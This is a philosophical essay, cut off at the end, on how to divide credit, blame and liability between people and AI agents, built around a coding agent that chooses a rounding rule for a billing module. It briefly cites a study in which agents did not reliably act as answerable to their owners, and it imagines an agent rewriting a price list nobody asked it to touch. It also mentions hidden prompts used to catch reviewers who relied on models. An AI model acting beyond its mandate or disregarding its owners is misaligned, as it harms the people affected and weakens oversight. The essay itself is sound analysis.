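# Apportioning Credit and Blame in Jointly Produced Human and AI Work

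## What can be divided between a person and an AI system

When a person and an AI system produce something together, other people have to decide who deserves credit for the result and who is responsible if it does harm. Joint work has always raised this problem, and editors, courts and employers have ways of sorting out what each co-author, building contractor or member of a surgical team did. These methods are harder to apply to AI systems, which settle many details that no person specified and which neither the law nor most philosophers treat as able to deserve praise or owe damages.

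Credit and blame are hardest to divide when the work involves AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps and choose actions their users did not spell out. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, contrasts asking a language model to draft an email with asking an agent to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference. The person who wants the email reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The person who wants the flight may hear nothing more until the agent has searched several airlines, compared prices, entered the payment details and bought the ticket. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation that goes wrong, attributes this discretion to vague, incomplete instructions. This is partial direction, in which a person sets the goal or some limits and the AI system chooses the rest.

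### The billing module

A small case of partial direction will test the various ways of apportioning credit and blame. A software engineer gives a coding agent a short instruction to build a billing module, which calculates what a firm's customers owe. The instruction does not mention rounding. Charges can include fractions of a cent, so the module needs a rounding rule, and the agent chooses one and writes it into the code. The engineer briefly reviews the module and approves it.

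The story then has two versions. In one, the module works and people at the firm praise it. In the other, it overcharges customers. The engineer gives the same instruction and takes the same brief look in both.

### Five things called responsibility

The question of who was responsible for the module is ambiguous because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he had a duty to them. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. Courts found him responsible for a crime and, separately, for the losses, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. The captain always maintained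 that the winter storms were responsible, but a storm can be responsible only in the causal sense, since it can sink a ship but can't be held legally liable.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's senses of responsibility to AI systems and attaches conditions to each. These conditions help to separate five things that people tend to confuse in disputes over joint work.

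Causal contribution is the difference a party's action made to the outcome, regardless of what that party deserves for it. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test from law, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The instruction, the rounding rule and the approval can all pass this test, because the overcharging required a module, a bad rule and a release. The test identifies causes but doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

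A party is morally responsible for an outcome if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for it, and causing the outcome is not enough. In Johnson's example, a driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash but may deserve no blame. Porter and colleagues also require that the party could in practice have chosen otherwise (control) and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (knowledge). For blame, they require in addition that the party fell short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. The engineer plainly had control over the approval. Knowledge is harder to establish because the engineer never thought about rounding, so it depends on whether a reasonable engineer would have.

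Accountability concerns who must explain the outcome, put it right or bear a sanction. A party can be accountable in this sense without deserving blame. Usage varies, however, and Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. Ye's (2026) position paper, *When No One Owns the Judgment*, treats accountability as extending well beyond blame to who must explain an error and revise the decision behind it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes up the philosopher J.R. Lucas's complaint that theories of responsibility dwell too much on blame, when people often look for the responsible person simply to ask why they did it.

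Liability is a legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm. The usual civil claim in common-law countries is negligence. According to Porter and colleagues, a claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Other forms of liability do not require the party who pays to be at fault. An employer can owe damages for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer can owe them for a defective product even if it took every care. Porter and colleagues still treat causation as necessary for liability, but Johnson says that strict liability, or liability without fault, can extend to parties with no causal connection to the event. Johnson's example is the maker of a defective product, which does have a causal connection, so the example supports only the weaker claim that liability does not require fault.

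Lastly, authorship is the status of being a work's maker, with the credit and sometimes the legal rights that follow. Institutions set their own rules for it. US copyright, for example, covers only expression created by a human. A person can cause a work to exist without being its author, as a patron does by commissioning a symphony.

### How they come apart

In the bad version of the billing story, the engineer may have to answer for a rounding rule they never considered. Ye finds the same pattern in peer review, where a reviewer can submit a model's objections to a paper as their own without being able to evaluate or defend them. The International Conference on Machine Learning prohibited language models on one of its 2026 reviewing tracks, used hidden prompts to look for violations, and then rejected hundreds of submissions. Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement does not establish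 which judgments the reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could have defended them. The billing engineer did little more than prompt, review and accept. In *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) say that a worker who does these things has "procedural ownership" but may lack any substantive authorship that would survive questioning.

People can also lose credit for work they did. Ye draws on interviews by Xiao and colleagues with managers, editors and journalists in Chinese newsrooms, where AI was widely used for drafting, summarising and translation. Journalists were reluctant to tell colleagues they used it, because colleagues might see it as laziness or weak editorial rigour. A journalist who had checked every source and stood behind every sentence could still expect to lose standing by disclosing it. The interviews are evidence of that fear but do not measure how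 much credit anyone lost. Imteyaz and colleagues describe a team member asking an agent to "clean up" the group's notes. The agent restructures the argument, and credit for the key ideas moves from one colleague to another without anyone intending it.

Legal sanctions can also be out of proportion to causal contribution. In 2018 an Uber car with a self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to step in when the system failed, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that the driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures, while Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge. They call a person who bears legal liability in this way a "liability sink", often because the nearest human operator is the easiest party to sue, and a person who absorbs the blame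 a "moral crumple zone". The billing engineer is similarly exposed, as the last person to handle the code.

A bill before the New Jersey legislature aims to impose liability without blame. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would class chatbots as consumer products and could make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026. Conversely, responsibility does not by itself establish a duty to pay. *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, a philosophical essay, points out that even when an outcome flows from a person's agency in the right way, it takes a further moral argument to show that the person has a duty to compensate.

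### The parties

Porter and colleagues recognise three kinds of actor: AI systems, individual people and institutions. For joint work, it helps to distinguish the user who gives the instruction, the AI system, the developer that built the system, the firm that deploys it, and any reviewer who checks the output before it goes out. One person or company may have several of these roles. In the billing example, the engineer is both user and reviewer, the engineer's employer is the deploying firm, and the agent's developer is a separate company.

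When the AI system is an agent, the user's role can be divided among several parties. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of how agents behave around their owners and other people, leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the person whose request prompted the action, or the organisation that deployed the agent. People around the agents often assumed the owner was responsible, but the agents did not reliably act as though they answered to the owner. When agents trigger one another's actions, even more parties could be responsible.

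The people harmed, such as the overcharged customers, have no share themselves, but they are usually the reason for dividing anything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, and those third parties rarely had notice of the agent's act or a way to challenge it. The person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy, so a settlement that satisfies the engineer, the employer and the developer may do nothing for the customers.

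### Whether an AI system can hold a share

Suppose someone judges that half the blame for the overcharging belongs to the agent. If an AI system can hold a share of blame, the engineer, the employer and the developer are together responsible for only the other half, and half of the customers' grievance is against software that has no money to compensate them. If it cannot, the agent's choice of rule is only a causal contribution, and the dispute is about how to trace any blame to the people who built the agent, those who put it to work, or the person who left the rule open.

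Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can be causes and can have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They argue that such systems are not voluntary actors, since they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers point to a lack of consciousness or understanding. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Gardner discusses, used the comparison of dogs and infants, which can kill but cannot murder. Gardner's own account would instead base responsibility on the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, good or bad, that actually guided the action. A coding agent can easily print a rationale for its rounding rule, but on Gardner's account we would need to find out whether the reasons in it guided the choice, or whether the text came afterwards and had no bearing on it. Establishing this is harder than asserting that machines cannot choose, and anyone who thinks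 that current agents do choose among options will want more argument for that assertion than Porter and colleagues give.

Some researchers do give the AI system a share. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which an AI model makes the decisions it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They attribute an error to the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism if a person working alone would have avoided it. If the person would have made the same error, responsibility falls on the person when the AI flagged the case, and on the AI and the designer when it did not. This last rule seems odd at first, because a flag would not have prevented the error, but Qi and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a trustworthy AI system should consider asking for help. The rule can locate a fault, but it does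 not settle who should bear the AI's share of the responsibility.

Lay people seem less troubled than philosophers by blaming a machine. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned tasks and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causal responsibility, blame, praise and liability to both to a similar degree. This is evidence of how people judge, but it doesn't establish whether their judgments are correct.

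According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, starts from the position that AI has no legal personality in English law and so cannot itself be liable, though people and businesses can be. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted statutes denying AI systems personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay critical of such laws, acknowledges that their sponsors want to prevent companies from shifting liability onto their software. Similarly, a Kentucky proposal would bar the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

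The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, however, raised separate legal personality for AI in a 2025 discussion paper. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes its concern about "liability gaps", harms for which no natural or legal person is liable. According to the legal news site Legal Futures, the Commission's reasons in favour included filling those gaps and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. These two reasons conflict, because someone else has to cover any liability the developer avoids. Claudio Zucca argues, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread its business over many of them, each holding very little capital. A share of liability assigned to such an entity would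 be worth only what the entity owned.

### Shares of a total and separate ratings

One way to apportion credit or blame is to divide a fixed total, so that a larger share for the engineer means a smaller one for somebody else. Another is to rate each party separately, without requiring the ratings to add up to a fixed total. The engineer and the employer might then both be fully responsible for the overcharging, or neither might be.

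Compensation is a fixed total that can be divided. The customers should get back what they overpaid only once, so the employer need not pay whatever the developer contributes. Blame does not seem to divide this way. Suppose two engineers had each approved the module after a brief look, and either could have stopped it. The second engineer's carelessness does not make the first any more careful, and it would be strange to tell the first that the second's involvement had halved the fault. Other people's conduct can still affect how much blame an engineer deserves by changing the facts about that engineer. If the developer had advertised that its agent always asks about rounding before it writes billing code, the engineer would have had a better reason for looking only briefly. The engineer would deserve less blame for that reason, not because the developer was also at fault.

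Confusing blame with compensation can lead to mistakes about either one. An employer does not become less careless by proving that the developer was careless too, and customers who can pursue two fully responsible parties are still owed their money only once. Formal scores differ in the same way. The Shapley value, from game theory, splits a total among the parties, while Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" rates each party separately. Whether causal contribution can be split like compensation or must be assessed separately for each party, like blame, is disputed.

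## Whether causal responsibility comes in shares

The legal philosopher Michael Moore has given a leading defence of the view that causation comes in degrees and that responsibility should vary with it. On Moore's account, a court asking who caused a harm is looking for a real relation in the world, which can hold more or less strongly. The law need only set a threshold for liability on that scale. If Moore is right, there is a fact about how much of the overcharging the agent caused, and judgments of blame can start from it.

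Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, distinguishes two ways in which Moore thinks causation varies. First, it weakens along a chain of events, and Moore proposes that it does so in proportion to the number of events it passes through. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition of a business loss today, but so much has happened since that it hardly counts as a cause. Second, causes that act at about the same time can differ in influence. If two attackers each strike a victim who then bleeds to death, Moore thinks the blow that drew more blood was more of a cause of the death.

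Both ideas apply to accomplices. Someone who lures a victim into an alley usually contributes less to the killing than the person who shoots, and the luring is also further back in the causal chain. In the billing example, the engineer's approval was closest to the overcharging, the agent's choice of rule was further back, and the engineer's instruction was furthest. On distance alone, the approval was more of a cause than the rule, and the rule more than the instruction.

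Beebee objects that nobody can count the events in a causal chain. A wedding contains vows and hymns, a hymn contains verses, and the dividing has no natural stopping place. Coding agents would make this a practical problem. A log might record the work between the instruction and the rounding rule as one task or as four hundred separate commands, and the developer's choice of the more detailed log can't shrink the engineer's contribution. Existing law doesn't fit any single rate of fading either. New Zealand allows Maori claims over government policies dating back to 1840. Yet Moore wants causation to fade within a single streetcar journey, so that a driver who speeds early on, and therefore happens to be passing when a tree falls, is not a legal cause of a passenger's injury.

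Moore offers no measure of differences in influence. Beebee points out that energy can't be the measure, because a hard punch transfers more of it than a gentle stab with a very sharp knife. If degrees of influence are basic facts that nothing else explains, two people who disagree about whether the rule or the approval was the bigger cause can only tell each other their intuitions.

### Counting sufficient sets

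Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees provide a measure of each party's share of causal responsibility. They start from the NESS test, which uses sets of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. For each party, they count the sets that would no longer be sufficient without that party's action, then divide this count by the sum of everyone's counts. The result is a version of the Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

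Suppose a harm requires A's action together with either B's or C's, and all three act. The sufficient sets are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is necessary to all three sets, B only to the first, and C only to the second. The number of sets to which each is necessary is therefore 3, 1 and 1, so A made three-fifths of the causal contribution and B and C made one-fifth each.

The overcharging required both the agent's rule and the engineer's approval, so the agent and the engineer each get half the responsibility. But the engineer also gave the instruction. If we count actions instead of parties, the instruction, the rule and the approval get a third each, and the engineer has two-thirds. If we add the developer's decision to release the agent, each action gets a quarter. The shares change even though the facts of the overcharging do not. The measure gives exact shares only after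 somebody has decided what to count, and the engineer and the developer would have good reason to dispute that decision.

A variant of the story shows another limit of the measure. Suppose the billing program rounds charges up if either of two settings is on. The engineer carelessly switches on one, and the agent, unprompted, switches on the other. Either setting alone would have caused the same overcharging, so neither is necessary when both are on, and the measure again assigns half to each. Yet in the original story the engineer could have prevented the overcharging by checking the rule, while in the variant the customers would have overpaid whatever the engineer did with the first setting.

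### Whether one thing can be more of a cause than another

Sartorio (2020) argues in *More of a Cause?* that degrees of causal contribution are an illusion. Sartorio's short summary of the argument, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, uses a bean dish as an example. The dish needs a lot of beans of any kind, and the cook happens to use black ones. It also needs a little cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The black beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, while the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio finds no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

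The instruction and the rounding rule are much like the cilantro and the beans. The instruction was closer to necessary, because without it there would have been no module and no overcharging, whereas without that particular rule the agent might still have chosen another bad one. But most instructions to build a billing module don't lead to overcharging. The rule was closer to sufficient, because the engineer reviewed the code so briefly that a bad rule was very likely to cause overcharging.

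The same kind of choice can also be more necessary to a failure than to a success, so credit and blame for it can differ. In the version where the module works, many rounding rules would have been acceptable, so the agent's particular choice was as replaceable as the black beans. In the version where the module overcharges, a different choice would probably have prevented the harm.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, apply a similar argument to their own joint paper. They imagine one author had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another spent the most hours, but on references and tidying that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. We can sensibly ask who contributed more hours or more words, but they argue that asking who contributed more causation adds nothing, because the answer would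 have to rest on one of these other quantities, which we could use directly.

The same shortcut works for blame. If one company put more pollution into a lake than another, we can say it caused more of the pollution without saying it was more of a cause. If the engineer had mistyped a discount that cost customers $1,000, and the agent's rounding had cost them $9,000, the firm could separate the two losses in the same way. It can't do this with the agent's rounding rule and the engineer's approval, because the same dollars depended on both. For cases like this, Baron and colleagues suggest relying on some other feature that comes in degrees, such as negligence. The firm would then ask how careless the engineer was in approving the code after a brief look, and how careless the developer was in releasing an agent that guesses at rounding rules.

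Baron and colleagues go further and argue that no overall ranking of causes is possible. They rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining several rankings into one. We would want a method that gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are, places one cause above another if it ranks higher in every respect, compares any two causes without regard to a third, and doesn't always copy the ranking for a single respect. Arrow proved that no method can do all of this when there are three or more things to rank. The theorem is less damaging here than it looks, because it applies only to rankings. If necessity and sufficiency are measured as probabilities, someone could average them and get a complete ranking of the instruction, the rule and the approval. They would then have to justify the weight given to each measure, which is close to Sartorio's original complaint.

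Defenders of degrees of causation reply that they never needed a single ranking. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, Joshua Goh's reply to Sartorio, gives the example of a man who gets drunk on a light beer and some moonshine. It is natural to think the moonshine was more of a cause. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, argue that people reason this way consistently and that scientists need to. A low blood glucose reading may have dozens of causes, and a list that weights them all equally doesn't help anyone prevent another low reading. But Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Their defence would help the firm decide whether to fix its instructions or its reviews, but would leave open how much blame the engineer deserves.

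### Whether company reduces guilt

Even if causal contributions had sizes, it wouldn't follow that they are shares of a fixed total. Derek Parfit argued against this "share of the total" view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, four people can together save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to replace anyone who drops out. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If each rescuer's share is a quarter of the hundred, staying counts as saving 25 lives and looks better than saving ten. But the miners will survive either way, and the ten will die if the rescuer stays.

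In another of Parfit's cases, there is no fifth person, and the hundred will die if any of the four leaves. One of them could leave and save fifty others. The share view favours leaving, because fifty is more than that person's share of 25, but leaving would save fifty fewer people than staying.

Parfit's cases suggest looking instead at the difference each person makes. Either a proper check by the engineer or a sound rule from the agent would have prevented all of the overcharging, so each made the whole difference. These amounts add up to twice the overcharging, which is a problem when dividing a bill but not when deciding what the engineer should have done.

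The two-settings variant is harder for this approach, since neither setting made any difference given the other. Parfit says that when two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, each acts wrongly because their acts together cause the death. This reasoning is harder to apply when software performs one of the two acts, because software may not be capable of acting wrongly.

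Courts have faced a similar problem with natural causes. According to Moore's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person whose act was sufficient for a harm is almost always liable, even if a natural event such as an avalanche was also sufficient. But a person who fails to prevent a harm is not liable if some natural absence would have allowed it anyway. If a court treated the agent's output as a natural event, the engineer's liability could therefore depend on whether the fault was switching a setting on or failing to switch it off.

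Michael Zimmerman made the parallel argument about guilt in 1985. He denied that a second wrongdoer ever makes the first less responsible, though he observed that people talk as if responsibility were a pie to be divided. Philosophers have taken three cases from Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that help to test this claim. In the first, a lone assassin shoots and kills the victim. In the second, two assassins fire together, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the third, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit.

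Zimmerman holds that the first assassin is equally responsible in all three cases. Every killing depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest. Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter that, for the hardy victim, one of those conditions was another person's shot.

Alex Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman about cases where either bullet alone would have killed, but not about cases where both were needed. Kaiserman thinks causes can act collectively. Baron and colleagues illustrate this with two people who surround a tree. Neither surrounds it alone, but one may contribute more than the other. Similarly, the first bullet fully caused the ordinary victim's death but only contributed to causing the hardy victim's death. Kaiserman treats the missing vest differently from the second bullet because, when we assign responsibility, we hold normal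 circumstances fixed as background and look for causes among what remains.

Even so, Kaiserman rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with a fixed total to be divided among people. If the second gun had fallen off a shelf and fired, the first assassin's responsibility for the hardy victim's death would be reduced just as much, although nobody else would be guilty of anything. So the engineer could be only partly responsible for the overcharging even if the agent can't be responsible at all, and nobody else has to be responsible for the rest.

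Here is how the positions treat the engineer when the overcharging required both the rule and the approval, and when either of the two settings alone was enough to cause it.

| Position | Rule and approval both needed | Either setting enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A cause | Not a cause |
| Braham and van Hees | Half of the causal contribution | Half of the causal contribution |
| Sartorio | A cause, to no particular degree | A cause, to no particular degree |
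| Parfit | Made the whole difference | Made a difference only together with the agent |
| Zimmerman | No reduction because of the agent | No reduction because of the agent |
| Kaiserman | Contributed to the cause | Fully caused the overcharging |

Responsibility seems most diluted in large groups. A voter seems less responsible for a motion that passes 9–0 than for one that passes 5–4, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the same result because it depends on how close each voter was to being decisive. Kaiserman points out that responsibility can also seem more diluted when a motion passes 100–99 than when it passes 1–0. Every winning voter was decisive in both votes, so decisiveness can't explain the difference. He suspects that it comes from picturing responsibility as a pie, a fixed total to be divided among the voters.

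If the release needed only one engineer's approval and five engineers gave it, no single approval would be necessary. Zimmerman and Kaiserman would still refuse to give each engineer a fifth of the responsibility.

### Later acts that break the chain

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wanted to capture how courts and ordinary speakers pick out causes, described a rule that can remove an earlier party's causal responsibility altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their view in three steps. First, a cause must be a necessary condition of the outcome, or at least a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Second, of the conditions that qualify, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal natural events can be causes, and the rest are background. Third, one of these acts or events is a cause only if no other comes between it and the outcome.

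Suppose a man places explosives by a prison wall, knowing the blast will kill a guard, then lights the fuse and leaves. The fuse goes out. A stranger relights it just to see an explosion, and the guard dies. Under the standard doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the death, though he foresaw exactly that harm. The result is the same if lightning relights the fuse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the law, a later human act breaks the causal chain only if the person acts voluntarily, without coercion, and independently of any motive the earlier party supplied. The person must also be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm or being reckless about it, because negligence is not enough. The last condition is that the person is a responsible agent, which rules out very young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

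The AI agent's unprompted choice of a rounding rule would probably not meet these conditions. The engineer gave the agent its reason for writing billing code, but not its reason for choosing this rule. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent meant to overcharge anyone or knowingly risked doing so. If AI systems are not voluntary actors, as Porter and colleagues hold, their choices can't be intervening human acts, however surprising.

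An abnormal choice by the agent might still break the causal chain, as lightning does, but rounding up doesn't seem abnormal enough. A billing module needs some rounding rule, and an engineer who leaves it open should expect the agent to pick one. If the agent had rewritten the firm's price list, which nobody had asked it to touch, its act would be much more like lightning. The act could then relieve the engineer of causal responsibility for the instruction without making the agent responsible for anything, and the customers would need some other ground for a claim.

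Kaiserman explains the fuse cases without any special rule about human acts. Lightning that relights the fuse relieves the bomber of responsibility as much as a stranger who relights it, so the stranger's guilt can't be the explanation. The bomber is relieved because, once the fuse had gone out, the original lighting was not sufficient for the death, unless we treat the relighting as part of the normal background. On this account, the engineer's responsibility for the instruction in the billing module case depends on what is normal for coding agents. If they routinely fill gaps with bad rules, we might hold that tendency fixed and regard the careless instruction as sufficient for the harm. If they nearly always choose sound rules, the instruction only contributed to the harm.

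The engineer's approval is a stronger candidate for an intervening act than anything the agent did. It came after the rule was in the code, and the engineer is a responsible adult whom nobody coerced. But the engineer did not notice the rule, so the approval was uninformed and the careless review was at most negligent. On Hart and Honoré's view, it does not break the causal chain between the developer's earlier conduct and the overcharging. If the engineer had seen the rule, understood that customers would overpay, and approved it anyway, the developer's conduct would become mere background. A developer therefore has an interest in showing users each choice its agent makes and asking them to confirm it, but this should protect the developer only to the extent that users understand what they are confirming.

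Moore rejects the category of intervening causes. He thinks later acts seem to relieve earlier actors of responsibility only because they add events to the chain and so weaken the causal connection. This again raises Beebee's question of how to count those events.

### What arguments from cases can establish

Nearly all of these arguments depend on reactions to invented cases. In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, Wright (2024) criticizes Moore for relying too much on intuition, especially his own. The same criticism could apply to others in the debate, though it is stronger against some uses of cases than others.

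If an assassin is no less guilty because a second assassin fired an equally fatal shot, then the presence of another wrongdoer does not always reduce guilt. Honoré uses a similar case against the but-for test in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Two huntsmen independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment, and the test implies that neither caused the death. Courts reject that conclusion, so the intuition against it has support from people who had to decide real disputes. But the philosopher David Lewis said he was unsure whether there is causation in such cases.

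Cases are much less useful for establishing amounts. A reader can be confident that the bigger wound mattered more but have no idea whether it mattered twice as much. The assassins are also poor models for the billing engineer, because both intend to kill. That intent may make them seem equally guilty whatever their bullets did, and Kaiserman allows that an assassin who only partly caused the hardy victim's death might be just as blameworthy as one who acted alone. The engineer didn't want anyone to be overcharged, so most of the blame would have to rest on the careless approval and what it caused.

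Intuitions conflict most over outcomes that would not have happened without both parties. Zimmerman thinks each party is as responsible as if it had acted alone, Kaiserman thinks each is less responsible, and Sartorio denies that causal contribution comes in degrees. The original billing story is such a case, because the overcharging required both a bad rule and an approval.

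## Whether AI work leaves credit or blame that nobody deserves

On Kaiserman's view, the engineer could be only partly responsible for the overcharging, with nobody responsible for the rest. Some philosophers think that work done with AI systems often leaves some credit or blame that nobody deserves.

### Why credit may be harder to earn than blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that people who use language models can easily deserve blame for bad results but find it hard to deserve credit for good ones. They begin with two general principles and apply them to language models. In order, the steps are:

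1. A person can deserve blame for a bad outcome they never intended, if they were reckless or negligent.
2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, a person must exert effort, show talent or make a sacrifice.
3. A language model lets people produce good work with little of any of these.
4. People can still be careless in how they use that work.

The same quick use of a model can therefore earn blame if it turns out badly but little or no credit if it turns out well. The billing engineer wrote a short instruction and looked briefly at the code, which took little effort or skill, so the engineer deserves little credit if the module works. But the engineer deserves blame if the module overcharges customers and a reasonable engineer would have checked the code more carefully.

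The first two steps have nothing to do with AI. Someone who inherits a house deserves no credit for owning it, but would deserve blame for carelessly burning it down. Language models matter because they make it far more common to get good results with little effort. In a 2023 blog post, co-author John Danaher quotes the published paper as claiming that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while standards for blame stay the same. The four steps don't support the claim about credit. They leave the standard for credit unchanged and imply that fewer people will meet it. The standard might rise for a different reason if credit depends on doing better than others could, since producing a working billing module is less impressive once anyone can get one in an afternoon.

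The steps also don't imply that users are always worse off. The engineer's lack of care explains both verdicts. An engineer who had tested the module thoroughly would deserve some credit if it worked, and no blame if the tests missed a fault. An engineer who took only ordinary care might deserve neither credit nor blame.

### Choosing, checking and training

How much credit AI users lose depends on what counts as effort or talent, and checking can count. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that people who vet generated text must give it extra attention, because language models can't assess the quality of the information they use. An engineer who worked out which charges might go wrong and tested the module on them would be using skill, and would earn credit for the module's reliability, though not for a clever design that came from the agent.

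A quick choice can also earn credit if it depends on knowledge. If the agent offers three rounding rules, the engineer may take only a second to recognise the one that the firm's contracts require, but this takes knowledge that picking at random does not. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, give a reason not to measure credit by effort alone. If Mozart composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would have needed, it may be no less of an achievement. They add that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, so an engineer who writes fifty prompts where one would do earns no extra credit for the other forty-nine.

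Someone who uses a model trained on their own work has put in the effort earlier. Danaher and Nyholm compare an amateur marathon runner with a professional, who may struggle less during the race but has spent years preparing for it. The amateur's run isn't a greater achievement just because it was harder. By the same reasoning, an engineer who had fine-tuned the agent (trained it further) on ten years of their own billing code could claim credit for a module it wrote in minutes. Lay people seem to agree. In a four-country experiment by Earp, Porsdam Mann and Liu, they generally gave users more credit for good output from a personalised model than from a standard one.

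The comparison with the runner is imperfect because fine-tuning, unlike running, changes a tool rather than the person doing it. A colleague could borrow the fine-tuned agent and get an equally good module from it. Most of the credit for that module would belong to the engineer who trained the agent, even though the colleague used the agent to produce it.

Under the asymmetry argument, people can still deserve credit for work they get others to do. The argument's second step doesn't require any particular kind of work, so film directors can deserve credit even if they don't act, operate a camera or compose the music. The same is true of managers, whose job is largely to get results through other people. A director who rejects nineteen takes and explains what was wrong with each one shows plenty of effort and judgment. Danaher and Nyholm likewise think people keep much of their claim to an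 achievement when they make the plans and machines carry them out, as when engineers design a car and robots build it.

The argument does reasonably count against crediting a producer who orders a film about a shipwreck and watches the final cut once, or a manager who delegates a billing module in one line and approves it unread. If the manager's team wrote the module, the team can receive the credit that the manager doesn't deserve, but if an AI agent wrote it, there may be nobody else to credit.

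### Good results that nobody achieved

Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap. They assess achievements by four considerations: how valuable the outcome is, whether the person's actions produced it without too much luck, what the person put into it, and whether they acted voluntarily. A lottery winner would not have won without the ticket, but winning is hardly an achievement because the ticket had the right numbers by luck. Danaher and Nyholm weigh the four considerations together rather than treating them as a checklist.

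If the billing module works, the outcome is valuable and the engineer acted voluntarily. But the engineer put little into it and never thought about rounding, so for the engineer the sound rule was partly luck. If the engineer had known that the agent nearly always handles rounding well, relying on it would have been less of a gamble. Even then, the engineer would deserve credit for choosing a good tool, not for the rule itself.

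The developer's claim to the rule is not much better. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 with strategies that surprised its designers. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the designers were not meaningfully responsible for its specific winning moves. Similarly, the coding agent's developer deserves credit for an agent that usually chooses well, but nobody there chose this rounding rule.

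*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation may make work less meaningful but finds the claim that it creates achievement gaps much less worrying, because that claim rests on conceptual ambiguities. Missing credit probably matters less than missing blame. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, which is why nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. Overcharged customers need someone to answer their complaint, but a firm with a working module can usually manage without anyone to praise, unless it has to decide on a bonus or a promotion.

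Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that automation may create achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may reduce opportunities for achievement on balance. Danaher and Nyholm's examples mostly support the weak thesis. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm loses a chance to use judgment, and an engineer who delegates billing code loses a chance to write it. To establish the strong thesis, we would also need to know what people do with the time they save. The engineer might use it to design something harder, while the warehouse worker probably gets more orders to fetch.

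### Harms that nobody could control

The better-known problem concerns blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds, like Porter and colleagues, that responsibility depends on control and knowledge. For ordinary products, people generally agree on who has control. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a lit candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

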